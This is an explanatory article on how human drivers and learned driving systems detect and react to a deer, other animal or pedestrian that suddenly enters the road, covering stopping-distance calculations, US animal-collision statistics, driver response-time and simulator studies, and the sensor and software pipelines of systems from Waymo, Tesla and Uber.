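# How learned driving systems and human drivers handle an animal or person who suddenly enters the road

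## What decides whether a car hits an animal that runs into the road?

A deer runs out of the trees beside a rural road and into the path of a car travelling at 100 km/h, leaving the driver a second or two to respond. Whether the car hits the deer depends on how far away the deer was when it came into view, how fast the car was going, how soon the driver responded, how well the tyres grip, and what the deer does next. In a sudden entry like this, an animal or person enters a vehicle's path with so little warning that only immediate braking or steering can prevent a collision. In a survey of American drivers by the insurer State Farm, the most common setting for hitting wildlife was a paved country road with little traffic, when the sky was not quite dark.

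Any driver, human or machine, has to complete four steps. The driver first has to notice the animal, which requires light, a radar echo or a laser return from it to reach an eye or a sensor and stand out from the background. The driver then has to judge what the animal is and where it will be when the car gets there, which is hard with a deer that may stand by the road for a minute and then bolt. Next, the driver has to choose whether to brake, steer, do both or carry on. Finally, the driver has to carry out that choice, for example by moving a foot to the brake pedal or sending a command to the brakes. The car keeps its speed during these steps. Response time is the time from the first evidence of danger to the start of braking or steering.

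The judging step can produce a miss, which is a failure to react to a real hazard, or a false alarm, which is a reaction to a hazard that is not there, such as braking hard for a shadow or a drifting plastic bag. Reducing one usually increases the other. A driver who brakes at every movement in the hedge will hit few deer but is more likely to be hit from behind.

### Who or what is driving

A learned driving system is driving software that uses trained neural networks for perception, and sometimes also for prediction and control. A neural network is a large mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Training means running it on examples, such as labelled camera images, and adjusting those numbers until the outputs are close to the right answers. Three rather different products now use these networks.

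Automatic emergency braking is a function that brakes by itself when it judges a collision imminent, while a human drives. Driver assistance steers and controls speed continuously, but a human must supervise and remains responsible. On the scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body, this is Level 2, and Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a well-known example. A driverless system, Level 4 on the same scale, drives without human supervision within a defined area and set of conditions, as Waymo's robotaxis do in several American cities. (At Level 3, which remains rare, the human may look away but must take over on request.)

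Automatic emergency braking, driver assistance and driverless cars differ mainly in their backup when a deer runs out. With automatic emergency braking, the human responds first and the software is the backup. With driver assistance, the software responds first, and the human has to notice both the deer and that the car is not slowing down. A driverless car has no human backup. A good or bad result for one product is therefore not, by itself, much evidence about the other two.

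### Stopping distance and sight distance

The distance a car needs in order to stop has two parts. During the response time t the car covers vt, where v is its speed. Braking at a steady deceleration a then takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2a). Together:

d = vt + v²/(2a)

At 100 km/h, a car covers 27.8 metres every second. If it decelerates at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, it travels 48 m while braking to a stop. A response time of 0.5 s adds 14 m, for a total of about 62 m, and a response time of 1.5 s adds 42 m, for a total of about 90 m. These two times are examples of a quick and a slow response, not measurements of people or machines.

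If a deer standing still in the lane first becomes visible at 70 m, the quick driver stops with 8 m to spare. The slow driver has only 28 m left when the brakes come on and hits the deer at about 64 km/h. If the deer first becomes visible at 40 m, both drivers hit it, the quick one at about 68 km/h and the slow one at the full 100 km/h, because the slow driver's car covers the 40 m before braking starts. Responding one second sooner still helps a lot, since a car at 68 km/h has less than half the kinetic energy it had at 100 km/h. But even a driver with a response time of zero would hit the deer, because the brakes alone need 48 m to stop the car.

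These calculations treat the animal as a stationary obstacle. A deer that keeps running is in the way only briefly, so the car can miss it without stopping if it arrives late enough. In the 40 m case, an unbraked car reaches the crossing point after 1.44 s. A car that brakes after 0.5 s gets there after 1.62 s, and in the extra 0.18 s or so, an animal running at 10 m/s moves another 1.8 m. If the car is 1.8 m wide and the animal 1.5 m long, the animal must run 3.3 m from the moment its nose enters the car's path until its tail leaves. The extra 1.8 m is more than half that distance. Braking helps even the slow driver when the deer is visible from 70 m, because the car arrives 0.22 s later and the deer runs another 2.2 m.

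The delay can also cause a collision, because an animal that would have reached the lane just after the car had passed may now run into the car's front or side. A frightened deer may also stop halfway or turn back. Braking lowers the speed of any impact, but whether it prevents one depends on the animal's timing as well as the driver's. Steering adds other dangers, such as hitting a tree or oncoming traffic.

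The stopping-distance equation also works in the other direction. Fix the distance d at which an animal would first become visible, solve for speed, and the result is the highest speed from which the car can stop in time:

v = −at + √(a²t² + 2ad)

The table applies both equations to the deer, again with a = 8 m/s².

| Deer first visible at | Response time | Impact speed from 100 km/h, deer standing | Highest speed from which the car can stop |
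|---|---|---|---|
| 70 m | 0.5 s | none | about 107 km/h |
| 70 m | 1.5 s | about 64 km/h | about 85 km/h |
| 40 m | 0.5 s | about 68 km/h | about 78 km/h |
| 40 m | 1.5 s | 100 km/h | about 58 km/h |

A driver who takes 1.5 s to respond can stop for a deer 40 m away when driving at 55 km/h, but even a driver who responds a full second sooner cannot stop in that distance from 100 km/h. If the slower-reacting driver has already slowed to 80 km/h, the car hits the standing deer at about 71 km/h, nearly the same speed as if the quicker-reacting driver had been doing 100. Slowing by 20 km/h therefore makes up for almost all of the extra second of response time. Speed has such a large effect because the distance covered before braking is proportional to speed, and the braking distance is proportional to speed squared. The effect is larger on a slippery road. If wet leaves or snow halve the deceleration,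 the braking distance at 100 km/h doubles to 96 m, while the difference between the two drivers' stopping distances stays at 28 m.

At the lower speeds driven in towns, response time accounts for a larger share of the stopping distance. A car going 50 km/h can brake to a stop in 12 m, but a driver who takes 1.5 s to respond covers 21 m before braking. If a child runs out from between parked cars 15 m ahead, that driver hits the child at the full 50 km/h, while one who responds in 0.5 s hits the child at about 29 km/h. To stop in time, the slower driver could have been going no faster than 27 km/h, and the quicker one no faster than 43 km/h.

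State Farm (2025) applies the same rule when it advises drivers to keep to a speed that lets them stop if an animal comes into the headlight beam. Few people calculate that speed on an empty road at night. Software can calculate it continuously if its developers have given it a sound estimate of how far the sensors can detect an animal in the dark. Better lights and sensors increase d only up to a point, because a hedge or a parked van hides an animal from a camera as well as from a driver.

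Engineers use similar calculations to judge whether a driving system did as well as a person would have. They build a reference driver, a computer model of a competent, attentive human, and put it in the same situation. The result depends largely on the response time they give the model and on whether it starts at the system's speed or at a speed a careful person would have chosen.

### How often cars hit animals

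Although any one driver rarely hits an animal, State Farm's *How likely are you to have an animal collision?* estimates that US drivers filed over 1.6 million insurance claims for animal collisions between July 2025 and June 2026. It puts a driver's average odds for the year at 1 in 145. The odds were 1 in 139 a year earlier, according to CollisionWeek's *State Farm Paid $1.9 Billion in Animal Collision Claims* (2026). The $1.9 billion covers only State Farm's own policies, while the claim counts are estimates for the whole industry. Deer accounted for more than 1.1 million of the estimated 1.7 million claims in that earlier year, when the odds varied widely by state, from 1 in 40 in West Virginia to 1 in 966 in Nevada.

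The Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Volume Trends* (2026) gives a preliminary total of 3.34 trillion vehicle miles for the twelve months to June 2026. Dividing that by the number of claims gives one claim per 2.1 million miles (about 3.4 million km), compared with one per 1.9 million miles the year before. These are averages over all roads, and only 31% of the miles were rural. If every claim came from a rural road, which is certainly not the case, the rural rate would be one per 650,000 miles. The true rural rate is presumably between that and the average.

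*Dip in deer strikes poses a mystery for insurers* (2023), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), provides a rough check on State Farm's odds. It uses records that IIHS's sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, collects from insurers, which fund both organisations. The records include more than 3.5 million animal-strike claims over 579 million insured vehicle years from 2013 to 2022, or about 1 claim per 165 vehicles per year. That is reasonably close to State Farm's figure, given that only 25 of the 37 reporting companies supplied data on animal strikes.

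Small changes from year to year are less reliable. The mystery in the IIHS title was an unexplained fall in animal-strike claims in November 2022, to 11.9 per 1,000 insured vehicle years, lower than in the lockdown year of 2020. In a later bulletin from the Highway Loss Data Institute, the lowest Novembers from 2014 to 2023 are those of 2020 and 2023, at 13, so the 2022 dip seems to have disappeared from the data. IIHS had considered whether automatic emergency braking caused the dip, since newer systems designed for pedestrians might also prevent some animal strikes. It thought the share of vehicles with automatic braking, about 23% in 2022, was probably too small for any effect to show.

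Claims are an imperfect count of collisions in other ways too. Comprehensive insurance pays for contact with an animal, and as Money Talks News' *State Farm Paid $1.9 Billion on Animal Collisions* explains, drivers with only liability cover have little reason to file because they will probably get nothing for their own car. A driver who swerves and hits a tree files under collision cover instead. The typical deductible, the part of the repair bill that the owner pays, runs from $100 to $2,000, so many small dents must go unclaimed. State Farm's total is also inflated by claims for rodents that chew through wiring in parked cars. The largest gap is the animals that drivers avoid, since nobody files a claim for those. The rate of one claim per 2.1 million miles is therefore a rate of collisions, and animals run out in front of cars more often than that, by some unknown factor. Claims also don't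 record how much warning the driver had.

Police records include even fewer cases. The Virginia Transportation Research Council's *Developing a Road Risk Model for Large Animal Crashes in Virginia* (2026) found that they substantially underrepresent crashes with large animals, so its model applies correction factors for deer and bears. Nationally, AAA Foundation's *Crashes Involving Animals* (2026) repeats an earlier estimate for 2017 of 350,000 police-reported crashes with deer and other large animals, 42,000 injuries and 300 deaths. It also announces a new study to update these figures.

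The best series on deaths, IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026), reports 210 people killed in 2024 and 234 in 2023, the highest total since the series began in 1975. The 2024 figure is about half a percent of all US road deaths that year, and roughly one death for every 8,000 claims. For 2017, IIHS reports 212 deaths and the AAA Foundation reports 300, probably because their definitions differ. IIHS counts a crash only if striking the animal was the first harmful event, so it excludes a driver who swerves around a deer and dies hitting a tree. Striking the animal did the most harm in only 63% of the 2024 deaths IIHS counted. In most of the others, the car went on to roll over or hit another vehicle or a fixed object. The federal database behind the series does not record species, but deer made up 77% of the animals in a review of 147 fatal crashes from 2000 to 2002.

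Insurance claims for animal strikes peak in November, during deer mating season, at more than twice the year's average rate, and are lowest in August. In Crawford County, Pennsylvania, the worst county in the IIHS ranking, the November rate was 86.9 claims per 1,000 insured vehicle years. Deaths in 2024, however, were highest from July to September. This may be partly because motorcyclists, who have no bodywork to protect them, ride more in warm weather.

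These rates are very low for software that learns from driving data. At the average rate, cars that recorded 10 million miles of ordinary American driving would be in about five insured animal collisions, perhaps three of them with deer. A loose horse or a bear might not appear in the data at all. Such events belong to the long tail, the many kinds of event that are each very rare but together make up a real share of the danger. Coverage is how far the kinds of event that a system meets in use also occur in its training or test data. Robustness is the ability to keep performing acceptably when conditions differ from the training data, a difference called a distribution shift. A system trained in Pennsylvania would undergo a large shift if its makers sold it in Australia, where the animal on the road may well be a kangaroo. Suncorp's *Aussie Drivers on a collision course with wildlife this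 winter* reports that drivers there lodged more than 24,000 wildlife claims in 2025, most commonly in winter and in low light.

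## How do human drivers react when something runs out?

Most drivers get no practice at reacting to an animal that runs into the road. State Farm puts a driver's average odds of making an animal-collision claim at 1 in 145 a year, and at that rate about 70% of drivers would go fifty years without making one. When a deer does run out, the driver has to identify it and decide what to do while the car covers much of the distance between them.

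Any response has four steps: noticing, judging, choosing and acting. Green's *Driver Reaction Time* splits judging in two. The driver first recognises the shape in the road as an animal, then works out that the animal and the car are on course to collide. Once the driver has chosen to brake, moving the foot from the accelerator to the brake pedal takes 0.2 to 0.3 s, and in an emergency the brakes need roughly another 0.3 s to engage. Turning the wheel is a simpler movement, and the few studies that have timed it found that drivers start to steer 0.15 to 0.3 s sooner than they start to brake.

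### Why there is no standard response time

The best-known figures come from Marc Green's 2000 review, *How Long Does It Take to Stop?* He analysed many earlier data sets and sorted the results by how strongly drivers expected to have to brake.

| Driver's expectation | Example | Noticing and deciding | Moving the foot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | Driver knows braking is likely | 0.5 s | 0.2 s | 0.7 s |
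| Unexpected but common | Brake lights on the car ahead | just over 1 s | 0.2 s | 1.25 s |
| Surprise | Pedestrian or car crossing close ahead | 1.2 s | 0.3 s | 1.5 s |

An animal that runs out belongs in the last row. Drivers take longer to react in these cases because they have to make sense of something unusual and may have to choose between braking and steering. They also tend to hesitate when a pedestrian or another car breaks the rules, because they expect the other to stop. All three totals assume daylight and good visibility.

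Green now warns against relying on his own numbers. He writes that no standard response time exists, and he objects to accident investigators applying 1.5 s to every case. One reason is that response time varies with urgency. On real roads, unsuspecting drivers who met an obstacle about four seconds away braked after 1.0 to 1.3 s on average, sooner than the times in the table. In experiments where the car ahead braked, average response times ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 s, and the gap between the two cars explained 88% of the differences between studies. But urgency doesn't always shorten response time. A driver whose only escape is into the oncoming lane may take much longer, because they have to check the traffic and consider which crash would be worse.

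Researchers also disagree about when to start timing a driver's reaction. Visual Expert, Green's website, describes a 1986 study in which Olson and Sivak had drivers go back to the scene and point out where they had first seen an obstacle. Timing from that point leaves out the time the obstacle was visible before the driver noticed it. If a deer stands in plain view for three seconds before the driver sees it, the reaction time is three seconds longer when measured from the moment the deer became visible.

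### The clock starts at the surprise

Johan Engström of Waymo and colleagues proposed a way around both problems in 2024. As Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* explains it, drivers are always expecting something, and response time is measured from when they see something that contradicts that expectation. They respond once the accumulated contradictory evidence crosses a threshold. A low threshold lets a driver respond quickly but also leads to braking for animals that were never going to move, while a high one makes the driver brake too late.

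Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023), in *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, compare several ways to put a number on surprise. The simplest is called surprisal:

S = −log P(x)

Here P(x) is the probability the driver assigned to the event before it happened. Suppose a driver sees a deer on the verge and gives it a 1 in 10 chance of stepping out in the next second. If it does, the surprisal is 3.3 bits, using a base-2 logarithm. If the driver had given only a 1 in 10,000 chance to a deer coming out of the trees, the surprisal would be 13.3 bits.

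Ordinary crash footage doesn't contain enough detail for that calculation, so Engström and colleagues also built a simpler version. People watched videos of crashes and near-crashes and marked two moments, the first surprising evidence and the point at which the danger had become clear. The interval between them is the ramp-up time. In 36 conflicts where a driver closed on a car ahead, the best-fitting line was:

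response time = 0.63 s + 0.47 × ramp-up time

The deer on the verge may be in view for five seconds, but the response time is counted from when it turns and takes a step towards the road, because until then the driver expects it to keep grazing. One step might lead nowhere, and the evidence builds as the deer keeps coming. If the evidence takes a second to build, the formula puts the response 1.1 s after the first step.

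If the deer is hidden behind trees, the driver expects an empty road, and a deer that runs out at full speed contradicts that almost at once. With a ramp-up time of 0.2 s, the driver responds after about 0.7 s. That is sooner than for a deer standing in view on the verge, but the driver probably has less road left. When the deer is in view, the driver's best chance is to slow down before it moves.

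This is compatible with Green's finding that surprised drivers are the slowest, because Green compared drivers who were ready to brake with drivers who weren't. Engström and colleagues looked only at drivers who weren't ready, and compared conflicts that developed quickly with conflicts that developed slowly.

The formula is at best a rough guide to how quickly drivers respond to deer. The correlation between ramp-up time and response time was 0.55, so ramp-up time accounts for only about 30% of the variation in response time. None of the 36 conflicts involved an animal, and the sample leaves out impaired drivers, drivers who had looked away, and events where darkness or fog hid the first sign of trouble. In the full model, evidence accumulates moment by moment. According to *Knowing When to Move* (2026), a review of such models, Engström and colleagues fitted it only to response times generated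 by the simpler formula, not directly to those of real drivers.

*A farewell to brake reaction times* (2016) supports the general idea. It examined real rear-end crashes and near-crashes and found that drivers built up their braking faster when the situation was more urgent. It treats braking as a fairly quick response to looming, the growth of the car ahead in the driver's view, rather than a slow reaction to an earlier event such as a brake light. An animal coming from the side gives a different cue because it usually starts at the edge of the driver's vision, as Visual Expert notes of pedestrians.

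### What drivers do in simulators

Johnson, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Looking for an out*, had 64 people drive a simulator at 40 mph (about 65 km/h) on a suburban road in Britain. After about 13 minutes of ordinary driving, an oncoming car started to move into the driver's lane, 5.15 s before it would hit them. The experimenters varied the car's path, and each driver met it only once. Drivers have to guess where an oncoming car will be, as they do with a deer.

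| Path of the oncoming car | Drivers | Braked | Steered | Avoided a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right across the lane towards the verge | 21 | about 60% | nearly all towards the road centre | 19 |
| Into the middle of the lane | 22 | about 60% | about 85% towards the centre, about 50% towards the verge (some did both) | 3 |
| Just over the centre line | 21 | about 20% | about 80% towards the verge | 20 |

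When the other car left an obvious gap, almost all the drivers found it. When it came down the middle and could have gone either way, 19 of 22 drivers hit it, although they could have avoided it by swerving towards the road centre without braking. The other three did this, but two of them then ran off the road while correcting. A deer that runs steadily across the road is more like the first case, and one that stops in the lane is more like the second.

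Drivers had much less time in a 1991 simulator study by Lechner and Malaterre, described by Johnson and colleagues, in which a car pulled out from the right and stopped in the driver's path 2.0 to 2.8 s ahead. About 80% of the drivers hit it, although they released the accelerator or began to steer after about 0.8 s and braked after about 1 s. Drivers with more time tended to brake or steer behind the car, while those with less tended to swerve in front of it, in the direction it was moving, often without braking. In a 2019 simulator study by Li, Rakotonirainy and Yan, drivers responded to a pedestrian either by braking alone or by braking and swerving in the direction the pedestrian was walking.

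Green explains this as a built-in tendency to turn away from a threat. The driver responds to where the threat is now and has no time to work out where it will be. If a deer comes from the right, the driver swerves left, the same way the deer is going.

The same swerve works if the deer stops or turns back, and the driver can't know beforehand whether it will. Johnson and colleagues therefore think that researchers who call the swerve irrational are showing hindsight bias. Lechner and Malaterre checked this by recalculating their results with other movements of the car, and the outcomes changed considerably.

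Waiting can help if the driver has time. *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026) describes drivers in head-on emergencies who notice the danger, wait to see how it develops and then act. In the head-on part of the 2019 study, drivers who steered to the side that turned out to be clear took 3.38 s on average to start steering, and all avoided the collision. Those who steered the other way took 1.41 s and typically crashed. A driver doesn't have time to wait that long when a deer comes out of the trees two seconds ahead.

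Studies that script an encounter with an animal mostly use moose. In *Driving behaviour responses to a moose encounter* (2016), 25 people drove 9 km stretches of simulated road eight times while the researchers varied the moose, warning signs, fences and forest. This design works well for comparing warnings, but it measures surprise poorly because surprise fades with repetition.

### What drivers do on real roads

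Li, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Crashes Involving Roadway Objects with SHRP 2 Naturalistic Driving Study Data*, studied recordings of 1,639 crashes and near-crashes from volunteers' own cars. Animals were involved in 365, including 108 with deer, 52 with dogs and 47 with cats. For most kinds of animal and debris, drivers had less than two seconds on average to react, counted from when the researchers could identify the object in the video.

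Drivers chose a safe manoeuvre in most of these events. They did best when the right response was to brake, and made more mistakes when it was to steer left or accelerate. Across all objects, each extra second available almost halved the odds that the event ended in a crash instead of a near-crash. These recordings can't show how often people avoid animals in general, because the study included only crashes and near-crashes.

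It isn't clear how many drivers do nothing. Johnson and colleagues cite two studies of real crashes, one in which 32% of drivers took some evasive action and another in which all did. They attribute the difference to data quality. Engström and colleagues discarded 5 of the 60 conflicts they examined because the driver had not responded.

Data on how drivers react to animals is slow to collect. For *Animal-Vehicle Encounter Naturalistic Driving Data Collection and Photogrammetric Analysis* (2016), Alden, Mayer and colleagues fitted cameras to 48 privately owned cars in areas with many animal collisions and recorded 360,000 miles of driving. At the national average, cars would have to travel about six times that distance to have one insured animal collision, so a study of this size has to rely on encounters that don't end in one. The paper describes the method and leaves the drivers' responses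 to later publications. In Savannah River Ecology Laboratory's *Looking Both Ways*, the researcher Pakula says that relatively little is known about how drivers manoeuvre to avoid wildlife, and that simulators and decoy animals lack the complexity of real encounters.

### Does being startled help?

Startle, surprise and trained evasive action are different, although people often say that a deer startled them when they mean that it surprised them. The startle reflex is an involuntary flinch in which the eyes blink and the muscles tighten before the person has worked out what happened. A loud bang is the classic trigger. Surprise, as Engström and colleagues use the word, is a mismatch between what a driver expected and what the driver sees, and it can build up over a second without any flinch. A trained evasive action is one the driver has practised, such as pressing the brake pedal as hard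 as possible and keeping it down.

Evidence on whether a flinch helps or harms a driver is indirect. Green cites the Yerkes-Dodson law from psychology for the claim that strong emotional arousal speeds up large movements and spoils fine ones. If this holds for frightened drivers, fright should help them stamp on the brake but make their steering worse. He adds that people are slower to make a second response straight after a first, so a driver who has just swerved left will be slow to steer back. In the simulator study by Johnson and colleagues, the drivers who left the road did so while steering back after the swerve, which fits both ideas. This doesn't show that fright was the cause, since a calm driver would also find it difficult to correct a hard swerve.

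There is more evidence on the effect of practice. Lechner and Malaterre's drivers responded faster when the emergency was repeated. Weber and colleagues had people drive a real car in a closed area while a headset showed them virtual traffic, and the drivers crashed markedly more often in the first of eight emergencies than in the other seven. But the first emergency also warned them to expect trouble, so the improvement may be due more to readiness than to skill, and a driver on an empty road at night has no such warning.

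### Why safety bodies say to brake and stay in lane

The Canada Safety Council tells drivers who meet a deer to brake firmly, steer straight and sound the horn in short bursts. Consumer Reports also says to brake and not swerve. This advice is not entirely obvious, because at high speed a car can move sideways in less distance than it needs to stop.

A car with a steady sideways acceleration a takes √(2w/a) to shift sideways by a distance w. Shifting 2 m at 6 m/s², the limit Johnson and colleagues assumed, takes about 0.8 s. At 100 km/h the car travels 23 m in that time, but it needs 48 m to brake to a stop. At 50 km/h, swerving and braking each take about 12 m. The case for swerving is therefore strongest on fast rural roads, where most people would expect to meet a deer.

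The calculation leaves out the second turn of the wheel that straightens the car, and it assumes the deer stays still. If the deer keeps running in the same direction, the car may still hit it, at an angle and at nearly full speed. Braking in a straight line at least lowers the speed of any impact. A driver who swerves may also miss the deer and hit a tree. Consumer Reports cites an IIHS figure that about 20% of all crash deaths happen when a vehicle leaves the road and strikes a fixed object. That figure covers every reason for leaving the road, so it shows how dangerous trees and poles are but doesn't show how many people die avoiding animals. IIHS's series on deaths in collisions with animals doesn't show this either, because it leaves out drivers who miss the animal.

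In the recordings that Li and colleagues studied, many drivers instinctively swerved or made another sudden evasive manoeuvre, even though a passenger car can generally drive over an animal less than 15 cm high without losing control. They risked a second, worse crash to save something that might have fitted under the car. In the same study, the odds of a crash or near-crash were 38 times higher when a driver was avoiding an animal or another vehicle, but this is close to circular, since people seldom take avoiding action when nothing is wrong. The events in which drivers took avoiding action were less severe than the others. The evidence is therefore against sudden swerving in particular, not against all steering.

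Moose are an exception because their bodies are high enough to come over the bonnet. The Canada Safety Council tells drivers to prioritise keeping the animal away from the windscreen and roof. The State of Maine's *WildlifeSafe Brochure* advises drivers to brake and steer straight, then let up on the brakes just before impact so that the front of the car rises, and to aim for the animal's tail end.

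### What people are good and bad at

Drivers can notice signs of an animal before they see it. The Canada Safety Council suggests watching for shining eyes and for a flicker in oncoming headlights as something crosses in front of them. Predicting what the animal will do is harder. *White-Tailed Deer Response to Vehicle Approach* found that deer took flight when an approaching vehicle was a median of 4.6 s away, which would be about 128 m at 100 km/h. But their responses varied widely, and none of the factors studied was associated with whether a deer would cross in front of the vehicle. A driver who sees a deer beside the road therefore has good reason to slow down but little basis for guessing which way it will run. Moose are somewhat easier to avoid because they cross more slowly. Smaller deer tend to run fast and straight across, so even an alert driver has little chance of avoiding them.

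The usual warning signs do little to make drivers slow down before an animal appears. In a simulator study by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, none of the drivers responded to ordinary moose signs. Half of the drivers also got a warning from a small computer in the car. They slowed by 10 km/h, stayed alert and braked in a controlled way when they reached a moose or traffic jam, while the others kept their speed and had to brake suddenly. For a driver who takes 1.5 s to respond, slowing from 100 to 90 km/h shortens the stopping distance by about 13 m. In *Experiencing moose and landscape while driving* (2015), a simulator study with 25 drivers, neither a game fence nor roadside vegetation, even where it could hide a moose, had any general effect on speed or on where people looked.

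A person can recognise an unfamiliar species as an animal and see that it is in the way. The drivers studied by Li and colleagues met ladders, a mattress and a blowing plastic bag as well as deer and dogs, and mostly chose a safe manoeuvre, although few had probably practised avoiding something like a mattress. However, Green lists novelty among the things that slow recognition.

Human drivers err mostly in noticing and judging. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (Lowe and Guvenç, 2021) cites a US survey of crashes from 2005 to 2007. Of the crashes the survey attributed to drivers, 41% resulted from recognition errors such as inattention, 33% from bad decisions such as driving too fast for the conditions, and only 11% from poor handling of the car. The survey covered crashes of all types, not just those with animals.

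Drivers commonly look away from the road even as a hazard develops. In 14 of the 55 conflicts where Engström and colleagues found that the driver had responded, the driver looked away between the first surprising evidence and the reaction. Green reports estimates that phones and in-car displays delay reactions by 0.3 s to a second or more. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 8 m in 0.3 s and 28 m in a second. Li and colleagues found that reaching for or moving an object inside the car multiplied the odds of a crash or near-crash by more than 28. Once something was in the road, drowsy or fatigued drivers had over four times the odds of a crash rather than a near-crash, compared with drivers who showed no such problem.

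Alcohol and drugs belong on the same list, but the response times above don't show their effect, because Engström and colleagues excluded impaired drivers. The 0.7 s response time for a hidden deer applies to a sober driver who is awake and looking ahead.

Seeing the animal, the first step, is much harder at night. Green stresses that people see contrast rather than light itself, so a brake light can be easier to notice at night but a brown animal is not. In the videos Li and colleagues studied, traffic cones differed from their background by an average of 199 on a scale of grey values, deer by 47 and dogs by 26. *Using Driving Simulators to Expand Moose Perception Data* (2007) supports an earlier finding from night driving on a real highway that the time drivers take to see a moose depends on where it is standing. High beams help drivers detect animals, while speed and fatigue make it harder.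 Darkness raised the odds of a crash or near-crash with an object by about 60% on unlit roads and about 90% on lit ones. Li and colleagues suspect the increase is larger on lit roads because road authorities tend to put lights in complicated places where crashes are already more likely.

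## How does a learned driving system detect an animal and decide to brake?

A learned driving system goes through the same four steps as a human driver many times a second and isn't distracted by a phone, but it can still detect a hazard and fail to respond. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, a test car operated by Uber detected a woman crossing the road 5.6 seconds before it hit and killed her, but it did not brake. The investigation of that collision produced one of the most detailed public accounts of how such a system gets from sensor readings to a braking decision.

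### From the sensors to the brakes

Suppose a deer comes out of the trees at night, 90 m ahead of a car travelling at 100 km/h. Up to three kinds of sensor can detect it. A camera needs light, but it records the deer's shape and colour, which a neural network can use to recognise it. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections to locate points on the deer's body, even in the dark. Radar does the same with radio waves. It produces a coarser picture, but it tracks speed and works through rain, fog and dust. Waymo, which uses all three in its robotaxis, argues in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that cameras alone are not enough for driverless cars. Tesla stopped using radar in 2021 and relies on cameras.

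According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the lidar on Uber's test car had a range of just over 100 m. The radar switched between a 20-degree field of view that reached 180 m and a 90-degree view that reached 65 m. At 90 m, a 20-degree beam pointing straight ahead is about 32 m wide, so it would miss a deer standing 20 m to the side of the car's path.

The software turns the readings into a decision in several stages. Detection finds that something is there, and classification assigns it to a category, such as vehicle, pedestrian or animal. Tracking links the readings from one frame (one complete set of readings) to the next to work out the deer's speed and direction. Prediction estimates where the deer will go, usually as several possible paths. Planning then searches for a speed and course that avoid a collision, and control sends commands to the brakes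 and steering.

Tracking takes time because measured positions are never exact. Suppose frames arrive every 0.1 s and the deer's measured position in each has a typical error of 0.3 m. A speed calculated from two frames would typically be wrong by about 4 m/s, which is too much to tell a walking deer from a running one. With five frames the typical error falls to about 1 m/s, but five frames span 0.4 s, during which the car travels 11 m.

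Most published timings cover several stages at once. The log of Uber's car has entries about 0.1 s apart, which suggests that the system updated its plan roughly ten times a second. After the crash, Uber ran the recorded sensor data through newer software. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the new version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 s before the original moment of impact and would have started braking more than 4 s before it. In that simulation, prediction, planning and the brake command therefore took less than half a second in total.

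Volvo, which made the car, simulated how its own automatic emergency braking would have responded. A warning would have sounded 2.5 s before impact, and the brakes would have come on 1.4 s before impact. Most of the 1.1 s between them is probably time for the driver to react rather than computing time, since the system is designed to warn the driver first and brake only if the driver does nothing. At 100 km/h, a car travels 31 m in 1.1 s.

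Tesla says version 14.3 of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), released in 2026, reacts 20% faster than before, according to the news site Electrek. The claim doesn't include the earlier reaction time, so it doesn't show how far the car travels before it brakes. If the earlier time had been 0.5 s and the new version cut it by a fifth, a car at 100 km/h would travel 2.8 m less before braking.

### Separate modules and end-to-end networks

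Developers used to build each stage as a separate module, and engineers wrote many of the rules that connected them. The main alternative is an end-to-end network, which turns sensor data into a driving path or control commands. Tesla says its system works this way. Teslarati, a site that covers the company, quotes Tesla's AI software chief, Ashok Elluswamy, as saying that training adjusts the whole network, from the controls back to the sensor inputs.

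"End-to-end" strictly refers to how developers train a network, so an end-to-end network can have several parts. When the final driving path is wrong, training adjusts every part that contributed to it, including the part that processes sensor data. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* cites Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov on this point to argue that the companies differ less than their publicity suggests.

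Waymo has disclosed the most about its system's layout. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two networks. A fast one combines camera, lidar and radar data to locate individual objects. A slower one, trained using Google's Gemini model, interprets unusual scenes, such as a vehicle on fire. Both feed a third part that predicts how other road users will move and plans the car's path. A separate safety layer then checks the planned path and can reject it. Waymo says the slower network is unsuitable for real-time control, so the response to a bolting deer has to come from the fast one.

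The British company Wayve also promotes a single network, but its published diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", and it has written about training an emergency reflex. Understanding AI suspects that this resembles Waymo's fast network, though Wayve has released little about how it works.

Separate modules can lose information. If the classifier passes on only the label "unknown object", the planner has no data showing that the object has four legs and is leaning towards the road. A network trained end-to-end can learn to pass on such details without anyone listing them in advance. But when a modular system fails, engineers can check each stage to find the fault, which is how the NTSB could reconstruct the Tempe collision. If a network maps images directly to steering, it may be much harder to find out whether it failed to detect a deer or detected it but predicted that it would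 stay still.

Waymo gives this as a reason for not using a pure end-to-end system. *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company tried such systems and found that they fell short of its safety standard at its scale of operation. Waymo is defending its own design, and the two posts in which it makes this case don't include the comparison.

### What happens with an unfamiliar animal

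A detector trained on categories can only report categories that its developers put in the training labels. If it has learned cars, cyclists, pedestrians and deer, and an emu walks into the road, it may label the emu a pedestrian. It may also give every category such a low score that the system ignores the bird. (Why so many animals are missing from the training data is a separate question.)

General obstacle detection looks for solid objects without needing to identify them. One method groups lidar points that lie close together above the road surface. Another divides the space around the car into small boxes and estimates which are occupied, producing an occupancy grid. An emu occupies some of the boxes even if the system has no category for emus. Teslarati's *Tesla Autopilot now enables the car to perceive space around it* describes Tesla's camera-based version of the grid method.

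This advantage has limits. Steam, spray and drifting leaves can also produce lidar points, so a system that brakes for every cluster of points will produce false alarms. Small animals can produce too few points to be detected. If a lidar's beams are 0.4 degrees apart vertically, they are 35 cm apart at a distance of 50 m, and a cat could fit between two of them.

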